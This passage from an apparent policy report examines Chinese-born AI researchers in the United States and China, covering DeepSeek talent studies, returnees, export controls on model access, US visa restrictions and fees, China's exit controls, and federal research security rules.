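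The best study of a Chinese company is Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. It traced the researchers who wrote the first five papers from DeepSeek, which released a model in January 2025 that rivalled leading American ones. Only 24 per cent had any American ties, and most of those had spent just one year in the United States. In June 2026 Johnston and Zegart published an update through the Hoover Institution, covering seven papers and 356 authors. They found career records for 271 authors, 145 of whom had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions.

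The update also found that 70.3 per cent of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and Johnston and Zegart warn that American institutions train researchers who then leave. The study cannot show how often that happens, because it included only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company and so excluded, for example, anyone who trained at Stanford and stayed at Google. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample has the opposite bias, since it started with people in America and left out anyone who had gone home before 2019.

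The DeepSeek study is better evidence that a Chinese company can reach the frontier with a largely home-trained staff. Foreign experience may still matter among the company's leading researchers. Ten of the 31 people who co-wrote all seven papers had purely Chinese careers, a smaller proportion than in the full group, and the 80 authors with some American affiliation were the most cited. Even so, most of DeepSeek's researchers never studied in the United States, which limits what an American official could learn about the company through those who did.

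### What the counts miss

A first degree is an imperfect guide to origin. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and took a bachelor's degree at Berkeley counts as American, while a Malaysian who studied at Tsinghua counts as Chinese. MacroPolo also counted Hong Kong as part of China. These errors matter little for broad trends but more for judging who could act as a go-between, because family, language and school friends may matter more than a degree. American export rules use a third criterion, nationality, so a list of Chinese passport holders would differ from a list of Chinese graduates or Chinese speakers.

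The career data come mostly from what people post about themselves. LinkedIn profiles go out of date, and few people in China use the site, so a career in China may be harder to trace than one in the United States. Ma and Yang's large sample should have much less random error than MacroPolo's, but its size does not correct for missing profiles or mistakes by the AI tools.

NeurIPS is also only one conference, and many company researchers have stopped publishing. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who left the American company Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025, observed in *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025) that people doing core research no longer write papers. If researchers at American companies have stopped publishing faster than those at Chinese ones, the American share of NeurIPS authors would fall even if nobody moved. This may explain some of the reversal between 2022 and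 2025, though probably not most of it, given how much China's universities have grown.

### What returnees bring home

The best-known returnee is Yang Zhilin, who took his first degree at Tsinghua and finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, in only four years. He had interned at Google and Meta, and Apple wanted to hire him, but he returned to China, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled that Yang thought he would always regret not trying to start a company. Yang founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Many American start-ups now use its Kimi models because Moonshot releases them for others to build on.

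Yang's career shows that one person can connect the two communities for years. He wrote influential papers with American colleagues, took his training home, and now supplies American companies with models. But as far as the public record shows, only technology has passed between the two countries through him. Neither Sheehan and Zhuang nor The Straits Times describes him conveying a safety concern or a political message.

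More senior people have followed him. Wu Yonghui spent 17 years at Google, rising to research vice president at Google DeepMind, before joining ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in February 2025 to lead basic research. Another Yao Shunyu, who studied computer science at Princeton and worked at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025. (Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026) distinguishes the two Yaos, who both attended Tsinghua.) VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* reports that Tencent had put its Yao in charge of all its main models by July 2026.

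Three headhunters told the Financial Times in April 2026 that they had helped about 30 AI researchers move from the United States to China in the previous 12 months, compared with fewer than ten the year before. The count excludes people who found jobs by themselves, but it is small compared with the several thousand Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors in the United States. Still, the loss of a few leaders may matter more than the total suggests. Of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's study, two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities.

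Returnees' knowledge is partly tacit. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, told reporters that they take home a sense of which research questions matter, how to run a laboratory and how to build networks. A research director at Tencent who used to work at OpenAI also knows how an American company decides that a model is ready to release, and could tell Chinese officials which of its safety claims to believe. That information might calm a rival's fears, but it could equally help Tencent compete, and OpenAI would have good reason to object if he gave details.

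Returnees at these companies may be closer to government than most academics are. In mid-2026 China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and another developer, Z.ai, to discuss whether to restrict foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*. Officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law. Companies that hire returnees therefore have direct access to officials, though nothing in the report indicates that a returnee attended. A leaks offence would also give returnees a strong reason to be careful with old friends in California.

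It is unclear how many keep those friends. World Journal warns that some returnees lose their international networks, but AlShebli and colleagues found that scientists who had moved from the United States to China still wrote more than a third of their papers with American co-authors ten years later. Their data ended in 2021 and covered only people who published, so the findings are weak evidence about a returnee at ByteDance today.

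### Old classmates and two languages

Many Chinese-born researchers who stay abroad have classmates in China's leading laboratories. The Yao Class, a selective computer science programme at Tsinghua, is an example. By the university's count at the end of 2025, more than half of the programme's graduates were working in China as academics, founders or company researchers. Many of the others presumably work abroad, so a graduate at OpenAI may well know people at several Chinese competitors. These friendships began before either person had trade secrets to protect, and they do not depend on conferences or grants.

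Nobody has published a good account of what these friends discuss. They could be comparing notes on how dangerous their employers' models are, or they could be talking about salaries and house prices. Published press interviews deal almost entirely with careers. At NeurIPS 2025, Nikkei Asia spoke to a Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance and another at the University of Florida who was thinking of working for an American defence company. Neither described passing ideas between the two countries.

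Bilingual researchers can also follow Chinese scientists' discussions of AI risk in speeches, essays and online forums that most Americans cannot read. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, published in the newsletter Logogram, complains that people who don't read Chinese sometimes assume no such discussion exists. It profiles three scientists who have spoken about safety, including the heads of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory. An American official who believed that nobody in China worried about AI would learn from it that some people in important positions do.

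Translating a Chinese speech does not require a machine learning researcher, and AI models now do it well enough for anybody to read the speech in English. A Chinese-born researcher can add context that is hard to get from a translated text, such as whether the speaker means what he says or is repeating an official phrase, and whether his colleagues respect him. But these judgements are hard to check, and someone who left Beijing ten years ago may be wrong.

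American ideas reach engineers in China without much help. Afra Wang's *Topology of "China AI"* describes an engineer she calls H, who studied in California and now works in China. He reads X every morning, uses English more than he did in California, and argues on LessWrong, an English-language forum where people often discuss AI risk. He thinks of "Chinese AI" as merely a geopolitical label. Wang met him on a tour for American technology writers, so he is unlikely to be typical. But if engineers in Shenzhen can take part in American debates directly, Chinese colleagues in the United States are less essential as messengers than they would have been thirty years ago.

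American laboratories employ thousands of researchers who grew up in China, but hardly any people who did their undergraduate degrees in the United States work in Chinese laboratories. Chinese companies instead rely on returnees for their knowledge of the United States. The American government could ask many people for advice about Chinese laboratories, provided that it trusted them and their employers let them answer.

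### Suspicion, secrecy and access to models

The Economist reports that some Chinese researchers at American AI gatherings feel they have to explain that they are not corporate spies. In a survey of 1,304 Chinese-origin scientists in the United States, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers. Researchers who feel this way have little reason to draw attention to their contacts in China, even innocent and potentially useful ones.

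Employers and officials have some reason for their fears, since companies do lose secrets. Metz and Tan give the example of a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. The breach shows that AI companies are targets, but not that their Chinese employees are to blame. Matt Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that nobody can know what share of people are spying, and argued that thefts could hardly match the contribution of Chinese researchers, who do a quarter to a third of American AI research. That is a good argument for hiring them, but it does not address the worry that one employee with access to a model's weights could do more damage than thousands of honest colleagues could make up for.

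Yao gives the clearest account of political strain inside a company. He wrote that about 40 per cent of his reason for leaving Anthropic was his strong disagreement with its "anti-china statements", particularly a public announcement that called China an adversarial nation. He believed most of his colleagues would also disagree with that description, but he saw no way to stay. He could not explain the other 60 per cent because most of it involved internal information.

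If Yao was right about his colleagues, Anthropic published its description of China even though many people at the company disagreed with it. That is some evidence against the hope that Chinese-born staff soften their employers' views, though outsiders cannot see what the company might have published without them. Yao also spoke openly only after he resigned, and he has since said that he can criticise whomever he likes because he has no mentor or old friends in the industry. Researchers who do have such ties would make better intermediaries, but they presumably have more to lose by speaking openly.

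American export controls create a more formal obstacle. Under a long-standing rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents, so many Chinese-born researchers who have lived in the country for years are exempt. For others, an employer may need a licence. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the exceptions available to nationals of partner countries do not cover Chinese nationals. The employer must apply separately for each person and keep them away from the controlled work until the government decides.

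On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to give any foreign national, Chinese or not, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models, even within the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials had earlier suggested barring all foreign employees of American laboratories from using frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order.

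Just Security argues that companies should screen employees more closely the more sensitive their access. Most staff would need only a basic check, while the few who could copy a model's weights would face detailed questions and continuous monitoring. This would be better for Chinese researchers than a ban, and it would address the danger from a single malicious employee.

Vetting researchers for access to sensitive work could weaken the channel to China. One model for such vetting is a rule for military technology, under which companies look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their nationals and business ties. Anyone who keeps in touch with a foreign research community is likely to have such contacts. A Chinese researcher who wanted access to the most sensitive work would therefore have a reason to stop visiting Beijing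 and let old friendships lapse.

The other problem concerns companies' tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The model's answers might contain controlled military information, and the government's policy is to refuse Chinese nationals licences for such information. Just Security expects that companies would probably have to exclude them from some of these tests. There are sensible security reasons for this, but these dangerous capabilities are also among the most likely subjects for talks between the two governments. Chinese nationals in American laboratories would therefore know least about the work most relevant to those talks.

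### Does a larger diaspora help governments cooperate?

None of the talent studies tests whether having more Chinese-born researchers in the United States makes the two governments more likely to cooperate. They examine which country is ahead, which keeps the best people, and whether America is training its competitors. Even defenders of Chinese researchers mostly argue in terms of national advantage. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Metz and Tan that people see a crackdown on Chinese talent as a threat to the American lead. Someone who accepts that argument may want to keep Chinese researchers in California so that they do not work for China.

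It is difficult to test whether a large diaspora improves relations between governments. Comparing many pairs of countries would not settle the question, because friendly governments give each other's citizens more visas, and so would have both larger diasporas and more agreements even if neither caused the other. Looking only at the United States and China avoids some of that problem but leaves a single case. The number of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors in America rose substantially between 2019 and 2025 while relations between the two governments worsened. This shows that a large diaspora is not enough to produce good relations, though relations might have been worse without it.

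Anonymous surveys could at least examine the earlier steps by asking Chinese-born staff how often they discuss AI risks with people in China, whether they have learned anything from those discussions that was not public, and whether any official or company policy team has asked for their views. The survey of 1,304 scientists shows that many would answer questions about their own safety. Questions about contacts in China would be more sensitive, and the people with the best contacts might be the least willing to reply.

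## Visas, travel bans and exit controls

Most Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories first entered the country on a student visa. Since 2020 the American government has made these visas harder to get and keep, and since 2025 it has tried to make foreign graduates much more expensive to hire. China's restrictions mostly stop people from leaving, and the known cases involve founders and company staff more than students. The United States now issues far fewer student visas to Chinese nationals, but it is less clear that American rules explain why more Chinese AI researchers work in China.

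### The ban on graduates with military ties

Donald Trump signed Proclamation 10043 on 29 May 2020 to counter "military-civil fusion", China's policy of making civilian science and industry serve its armed forces. In the proclamation, the White House accused China of using some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property".

The ban covers Chinese nationals who apply for F visas, for students, or J visas, for exchange visitors, including many visiting researchers. Undergraduates are exempt. Other applicants are barred if they receive money from an organisation that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, or have ever studied, worked or done research at one. The text, reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, makes exceptions for people whose entry is in the national interest and for fields that would not help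 military-civil fusion. A machine learning researcher would struggle to use the second exception because AI has so many military uses.

The State Department must also consider revoking the visas of people already in the country who meet the same criteria, according to the immigration law firm BAL. Fortune (2020) reported that the department had revoked about 1,000 visas by September 2020. Joe Biden kept the proclamation, and it is still in force.

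The proclamation does not name the organisations it covers. In Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials*, an immigration lawyer uses the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" to identify them. The June 2026 version has 188 entries. Alibaba and Baidu are on it because the Pentagon considers them affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Under this interpretation, a student who once worked at Alibaba could be refused a visa for a doctorate at Stanford. Consular officers may interpret the proclamation more narrowly, and Alibaba is suing over its listing. But Alibaba publishes so many papers at the main machine learning conferences that even occasional refusals would affect many careers.

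The proclamation does not cover work visas or the visitor visas that people use for conferences. A professor with military ties may therefore be able to attend a week-long conference in San Diego, while a former student from the professor's laboratory cannot start a doctorate there.

### Revocations and bans by nationality

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields". He also promised to scrutinize all future applicants from China and Hong Kong more closely. There were about 280,000 Chinese students in the country, according to WBHM's *Rubio says U.S. will 'aggressively' revoke visas for many Chinese students*. Two weeks later, as part of a trade truce, Trump said Chinese students could continue to attend American universities.

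It is unclear how many Chinese students then lost their visas. The State Department had revoked 8,000 student visas from all countries by January 2026, according to the Association of American Universities' *Policy Actions Aimed at International Students and Scholars* (2026). By November it had revoked more than 300,000 visas of all kinds. *US revoked 300,000 visas under Trump*, by Vats, notes that the department gave no breakdown by country, apart from about 700 Chinese nationals accused of travelling to give birth. The student total is consistent with a few thousand Chinese students losing their visas, but not with the mass revocation that Rubio seemed to threaten.

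Other measures apply to students from every country. The State Department stopped scheduling student visa interviews in late May 2025 and resumed about a month later. Applicants now have to make their social media accounts public so officials can read them. In December 2025 the department extended this requirement to skilled workers.

The broadest restrictions depend on nationality alone. In June 2025 Trump fully or partly barred nationals of 19 countries, and in December he raised the number to 39 and added people travelling on Palestinian Authority documents. He cited poor vetting information and visitors who overstayed. China is not on the list, but Iran is under a full ban. *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (Alexander 2026) reports that the number of student visas for Iranians fell by more than 90 per cent that year.

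People from the listed countries who already study in the United States can generally stay, but Stony Brook University's *Presidential Proclamation* warns them that they might not be allowed back in if they travel abroad. An Iranian doctoral student in New York would therefore take a serious risk by going to Sydney to present a paper at NeurIPS.

### The price of hiring a foreign graduate

A foreign student who finishes a doctorate in the United States usually starts work under Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets science and technology graduates stay for up to three years on their student visas. An employer that wants to keep a graduate longer often applies for an H-1B, a visa for skilled workers. Companies compete for 85,000 new H-1Bs a year in a lottery, while universities and many research organisations are exempt from the limit. The government has tried to charge both groups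 of employers large fees.

| Measure | Fee | Whom it affects | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B proclamation, September 2025 | $100,000 | New workers hired from abroad | Blocked by two courts, appeals pending |
| H-1B rule, August 2026 | $103,265 | New workers under the annual limit, including graduates of American universities | Still a proposal in mid-November |
| OPT rule, October 2026 | $70,000, plus $30,000 for an extension | Foreign graduates starting work in the United States | Still a proposal in mid-November |

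CBS News' *USCIS clarifies who must pay $100,000 fee for H-1B visas* explains that the first fee did not apply to students already in the country who switched from a student visa to an H-1B. An American company could hire a Chinese graduate of Stanford this way without paying the fee, but had to pay it to hire a Tsinghua graduate who was still in Beijing.

In December 2025 a judge in Washington upheld Trump's $100,000 fee on H-1B petitions. In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down as a tax that Congress had not authorised, and an appeals court refused to suspend that decision, according to The National Law Review's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision*. Trump still extended the fee to September 2027. A court in California then blocked it too, and officials have begun to approve petitions without the payment, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving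 H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*.

The proposed $103,265 fee would matter more for Chinese researchers, because employers would also pay it for foreign graduates of American universities. McKenzie (2026) notes that universities and nonprofit and government research organisations would be exempt. Officials are using the ordinary rule-making process this time, which may help the fee survive in court. Pabian Law (2026) still described the fee as a proposal on 13 November.

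Universities would pay the OPT fee for each graduate, according to 凤凰网's *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026). If both proposals took effect, a university and an employer might together pay $203,265 to move one graduate from a doctorate to an H-1B. OpenAI or Google would probably pay its share for someone it badly wanted, since some AI researchers earn many times that amount. A start-up might not, and a university would have little reason to spend $70,000 to help a graduate work for another employer.

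Another change to the H-1B might even help AI companies. A rule the government finalized in December 2025 gives better-paid applicants a higher chance in the lottery. The Association of American Universities worries about the effect on recent graduates, who usually earn less, but new machine learning PhDs are often an exception.

The government also tried to replace students' open-ended permission to stay with a limit of four years. American doctorates in computer science often take five years or more, so many students would have had to apply for an extension partway through their research. A federal court blocked the rule on 14 September 2026, the day before it was to take effect.

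### Getting to a conference

Researchers who want to attend a conference in the United States normally apply for a visitor visa. A consular officer can refuse if the applicant might not go home afterwards, or can hold the application for extra security checks. NeurIPS usually announces its decisions in late September, about ten weeks before the conference starts, so an author whose check takes three months will miss the meeting. Since October 2025, applicants have had to attend an interview in the country where they live. The Association of American Universities says the new interview rules have lengthened waiting times.

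Official figures do not separate conference trips from holidays and other visits, so it is unknown how many researchers miss conferences because of visas. The evidence consists of individual accounts, such as Yasser Roudi's, and complaints from organisers. Other Western countries cause similar problems. In 2018 Canada refused visas to dozens of researchers, most of them African, who wanted to attend a NeurIPS workshop in Montreal. In 2026 some Chinese authors missed IJCAI because they had no visa for Germany.

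### China's controls on leaving

In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive to use in negotiations. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. In 2026 the authorities stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China. Meta had agreed to buy the company, which its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore.

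Rules introduced in 2026 also let officials stop people from leaving the country over breaches of export controls. Controls on technology can cover know-how as well as goods, so a researcher may not be sure which conversations abroad are safe. Even a company that has done nothing wrong might prefer to keep its best engineers at home.

Journalists learned of the travel advice and the passports from unnamed sources, and nobody has published a count of the people affected. A Chinese engineer may learn of an exit ban only at the airport and is unlikely to get it overturned. The US government, by contrast, has to publish most of its immigration rules, and universities, companies and states have persuaded judges to block several of them.

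These controls matter for relations between the two governments because they affect people who know a great deal about China's most capable models. A Tsinghua professor may still be free to discuss AI risks in Singapore when a DeepSeek engineer is not. Americans at such a meeting would learn less about what Chinese companies do than about what Chinese academics think.

China is more welcoming to people who want to enter. The Straits Times describes generous research grants and a new K visa, which young scientists and engineers can apply for without an invitation from a Chinese employer. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping also invited 100,000 American students to visit China over five years, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). Even if they all go, a study tour of a few weeks would not build the research ties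 that a doctorate does. So few Americans work in Chinese AI laboratories that even a hundred long-term researchers would be a large increase.

### The case for screening and its cost

Supporters of screening argue that it has to happen before a researcher arrives, because a court can punish someone who copies a file but nobody can take back what a researcher has learned. The Chinese government can also put pressure on a student through relatives at home, so even a well-meaning applicant may pose a risk. In its 2020 fact sheet, the White House presented the proclamation as a way to stop China from using graduate students to steal technology. Some Chinese universities, such as Beihang in Beijing, do a great deal of military research, and an officer with a few minutes for each interview can check where an applicant studied far more easily than what the applicant intends.

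The objection to such a rule is that most people with these ties pose no risk. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 people apply and 20 of them would pass on sensitive work. Suppose also that the rule covers 2,000 applicants, including 15 of those 20. It would stop three quarters of the dangerous applicants, but more than 99 per cent of the people it turned away would be harmless. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the 15 could do and what the other 1,985 would have contributed.

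In machine learning, the damage a doctoral student could do is probably limited, because universities expect to publish most of what their students learn and the most valuable secrets are in companies. Many students later join those companies, but employers could screen them then, knowing the specific job.

Britain screens people by subject. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive fields must obtain a certificate before they apply for a visa. Citizens of the European Union, the United States and several other allies are exempt. Applicants describe what they plan to study, and officials judge whether the knowledge could help someone build weapons. A graduate of a suspect university can therefore make a case for a harmless project, which the American proclamation allows only through narrow exceptions. But applicants may wait weeks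 for an answer, and their projects can change after they arrive.

### How visas and enrolment have changed

The United States issued 28 per cent fewer student visas to Chinese nationals in 2025 than in 2024, according to Alexander. The fall was steeper in summer, when most new students apply. Chinese nationals received 40,034 student visas from May to August, down from 61,075 a year earlier, according to Center for Immigration Studies figures quoted in LaChance's *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (2026). The center is a think tank that favours less immigration. Caixin's *U.S. Student Visas for Chinese and Indian Nationals Plummet Under Trump* (2026) reports that the worldwide refusal rate reached its highest level in a decade, so fewer applications were not the only cause of the fall.

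Rules aimed at China cannot explain most of this. Over the same summer, student visas fell by 36 per cent worldwide and by 62 per cent for Indians, according to The PIE News' *US visa issuance fell by 36% last summer* (2026). The interview pause affected applicants of all nationalities, and in June the number of student and exchange visas was half that of the previous June.

Enrolment changes more slowly because it includes people who arrived earlier. IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026) reports 254,458 Chinese students in the United States in the 2025–26 academic year, including people on OPT. That was 4 per cent fewer than the year before and down from a peak of about 373,000 in 2019–20.

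The decline since then has been greatest among undergraduates, whom the 2020 proclamation exempts. The number of Chinese undergraduates has halved from its peak, while the number of graduate students has fallen by 17 per cent, according to 虎嗅网's *中国赴美留学少了一半* (2026). The proclamation may well have kept out some graduate students, but it did not bar undergraduates, so the pandemic, the cost of American degrees and better universities at home must explain much of the overall decline.

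Nearly a quarter of the remaining Chinese students, about 59,000 people, study mathematics or computing. The share studying business has fallen from 29 to 11 per cent. The students who still come are therefore more likely than before to study the subjects that worry security officials.

Doctoral students matter most for machine learning research, and so far their numbers have not fallen. Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26* reports that the number of foreign doctoral students rose by 3 per cent while that of master's students fell by 22 per cent. Yeni Şafak's *New international student enrollment in US falls 15% this fall* cites visa records from October 2026, in which active visas were down 15 per cent for master's students and up 6 per cent for doctoral students. Doctoral students usually get a salary from their university, so higher costs deter them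 less.

These figures cover all countries and could hide a fall among Chinese students. They also count all current doctoral students, so they change slowly when admissions fall. If a university admitted a fifth fewer doctoral students in one year and each student stayed for five years, its total would drop by only 4 per cent that year. A decline that began in 2025 might not be obvious until 2028.

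The number of foreign graduate students at 809 American institutions surveyed in autumn 2026 was 15 per cent lower than a year earlier. Of the institutions that reported declines, 88 per cent blamed the visa process and 60 per cent said students had enrolled in other countries, according to The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026). Ted Mitchell, president of the American Council on Education, was also concerned about graduate students who had started their courses and decided not to return. The reasons given for the declines are administrators' beliefs, and administrators may notice a refused visa more readily than an applicant who chose a job in Shenzhen instead.

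### Visas or jobs in China

Ma and Yang of the Carnegie Endowment credit both jobs and visa rules for the growing share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China. The newest restrictions came too late to be a cause, because the researchers in the 2025 sample had submitted their papers to NeurIPS by mid-May, before Rubio's announcement or either H-1B fee. The 2020 proclamation remains a possible cause, but the share had already risen 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, when the pandemic also made travel very difficult.

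Ma and Yang found that 77 per cent of researchers with South Korean first degrees work in South Korea, a higher share than China's. South Korea is an American ally, and its students face no restriction like Proclamation 10043. A country with strong universities and technology companies can evidently keep most of its researchers without American visa restrictions, so jobs at home are a plausible explanation for why Chinese researchers work in China too.

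The drop in applications for American doctorates that a Tsinghua careers adviser described is harder to interpret. Students who expect a visa refusal may never apply, which makes them hard to distinguish from those who preferred to stay. Research funding may also be a cause. Fanta Aw, head of NAFSA, an American association for international education, says students worry about it and have more alternatives than they did ten years ago.

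A better test would compare Chinese computer science graduates from universities that the proclamation covers with graduates from similar universities that it does not, since both groups face the same job market in China. If the share going to the United States had fallen much further in the first group since 2020, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the proclamation's effect. Many of the first group might have gone to Britain or Singapore instead, so researchers would need to track moves to those countries too.

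On the evidence so far, American policy clearly reduced the number of visas in 2025, but before then jobs in China probably did more than policy to keep established researchers at home. The two causes also reinforce each other, because a good offer from ByteDance looks better to a student who might lose an American visa halfway through a doctorate.

### Why losing students may matter more

A senior scientist who cannot get a visa usually has old colleagues abroad and can meet them in another country or talk to them by video, but a student who never studies abroad has no such colleagues. Doctoral students in the United States spend years in one laboratory, where they learn how Americans argue about evidence and whom they trust. AlShebli and colleagues found that those who return to China often keep writing papers with American colleagues.

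The benefit for diplomacy can take much longer to appear. T. D. Lee and Zhu Guangya were students more than forty years before the nuclear talks that Lee helped arrange. Nobody could have predicted then which students would matter, so a government that admits only people who already look important would miss most of the useful friendships.

This argument depends on how soon the two governments need to cooperate. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will finish in about 2031 and may not advise a minister until the 2040s. If the most important decisions about advanced AI come in the next few years, the loss of new students will hardly affect them. China's restrictions on senior company researchers would then do more damage, because American experts would need to meet those researchers now.

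## Research security rules and joint work with China

A Chinese researcher who gets a visa and a job at an American university still has to satisfy the university's research security office, and so do American colleagues who work with China. Most research security rules are conditions on federal funding. They became much stricter about Chinese partners in 2026, mainly through changes government agencies made after Congress turned down a harsher law.

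### How a university checks a project

Suppose a machine learning professor wants Pentagon money for a project with a colleague at Fudan University in Shanghai. She has to list every post she holds and all her research funding, American or foreign. She also has to certify that she does not belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". The CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on chip manufacturing and research, uses that name for certain schemes linked to countries such as China and Russia. These schemes reward researchers for things such as handing over unpublished data, recruiting others or concealing the arrangement. Her university checks her foreign partners against government lists before it submits the application.

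If reviewers like the science, officials look at her connections over the past five years, following the Department of War's *Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Because Fudan is on one of 13 prohibited lists, they have to refuse the Fudan project unless a senior official grants a waiver. If her only connection to Fudan were a paper she wrote with someone there three years earlier, they could fund her on conditions that they choose case by case. The department does not treat co-authorship alone as a reason to refuse funding, and its definition of affiliation excludes students.

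Export controls can require universities, as well as AI companies, to get a licence before sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals, but most academic machine learning falls under the exemption for fundamental research. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* traces the exemption to a Reagan administration directive, still in force, to keep the results of such research as unrestricted as possible.

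A laboratory can lose the exemption by agreeing to keep its work secret. If a company lends a professor an unreleased model and forbids him to publish the details, he may need a licence before a Chinese doctoral student can work on it. Whether he needs one depends on the technology, the student's nationality and institution, and what the student will do with it.

### The China Initiative and Gang Chen

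The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. In many of its cases against academics, prosecutors charged scientists with fraud or false statements, rather than theft, for failing to tell a funding agency about a Chinese post or grant.

FBI agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on 14 January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese connections from the Department of Energy. MIT paid for his defence and explained that much of the Chinese money in question came from its own agreement with a university in Shenzhen. A year later, prosecutors dropped the case after department officials told them that Chen had no duty to disclose the Chinese posts. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues,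 2026) mentions that he has since moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics.

Other cases also failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, after a first jury could not agree. But a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his ties to a university in Wuhan and his income from it. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the Initiative by late 2021 and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's national security division, ended the programme in February 2022. He said he had seen no sign that prejudice had influenced any decision, but accepted that the Initiative had created a harmful impression of bias.

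Alongside the criminal cases, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wrote to universities about scientists it suspected of undisclosed foreign ties. *Science* reported in 2023 that the agency had raised concerns about 246 scientists and that 103 of them had lost their jobs. A university that fears for its grants may dismiss someone on evidence too weak to convict them, so the government's suspicions ended more careers than the collapsed criminal cases suggest.

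### New conditions on federal money

On the day of Chen's arrest, Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which required agencies to standardise what scientists must disclose and universities with more than $50 million a year in federal research money to run research security programmes. Joe Biden's administration kept the memorandum and wrote detailed guidance for it. This was an improvement for scientists, who had previously faced different forms and unclear instructions from each agency. The CHIPS and Science Act then barred members of malign talent programmes from federally funded projects.

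Disputes about disclosure continue even with clearer forms. In April 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the academic computer science in the United States, suspended 18 grants to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that the agency claimed Berkeley had not disclosed enough about foreign funding. An agency can suspend funding without proving anything in court, so it can disrupt research on suspicion sooner than a prosecutor can.

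The two governments have also narrowed their agreement on science, which they first signed in 1979 and for decades renewed about every five years. The December 2024 version covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI. It adds promises about researchers' safety and about sharing data on equal terms. Professors never needed the agreement to write papers together, so the change hardly affects them directly. It matters more for government agencies, which would probably need another legal basis to develop tests for AI models together.

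### A failed bill and the rules that followed

In September 2025 the House of Representatives attached the SAFE Research Act to its annual defence bill. The act would have denied federal money to researchers who had worked with institutions it classed as hostile foreign entities at any time in the previous five years. A professor could therefore have lost funding because of a paper that broke no rule when she wrote it. BioCentury (2025) gave the example of a collaboration the act would have barred, a study in *Cell* in which scientists at the US National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities searched data from 8,575 tumours for new treatment targets.

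University associations objected that the five-year search would be virtually impossible to carry out. The act would also have required details of gifts of any size, personal travel and conference attendance, and AAU, the association of leading American research universities, complained that nobody had explained what the government would do with them. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) repeats another objection, that the act did not clearly define "affiliation" and so left room for biased enforcement. In December 2025 House and Senate negotiators dropped the act. McKenzie reports that they kept a much narrower limit, first passed a year earlier, on Pentagon money for projects with certain listed Chinese and Russian institutions, and extended it for one year with case-by-case waivers.

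A month later the Pentagon went further on its own authority. Its risk rules for 2025 had referred to four lists of foreign organisations, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. The 2026 version forbids funded research with anyone on any of 13 lists, or with their employees. One of these is the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which includes Alibaba, so a professor cannot use a Pentagon grant for a project with an Alibaba engineer.

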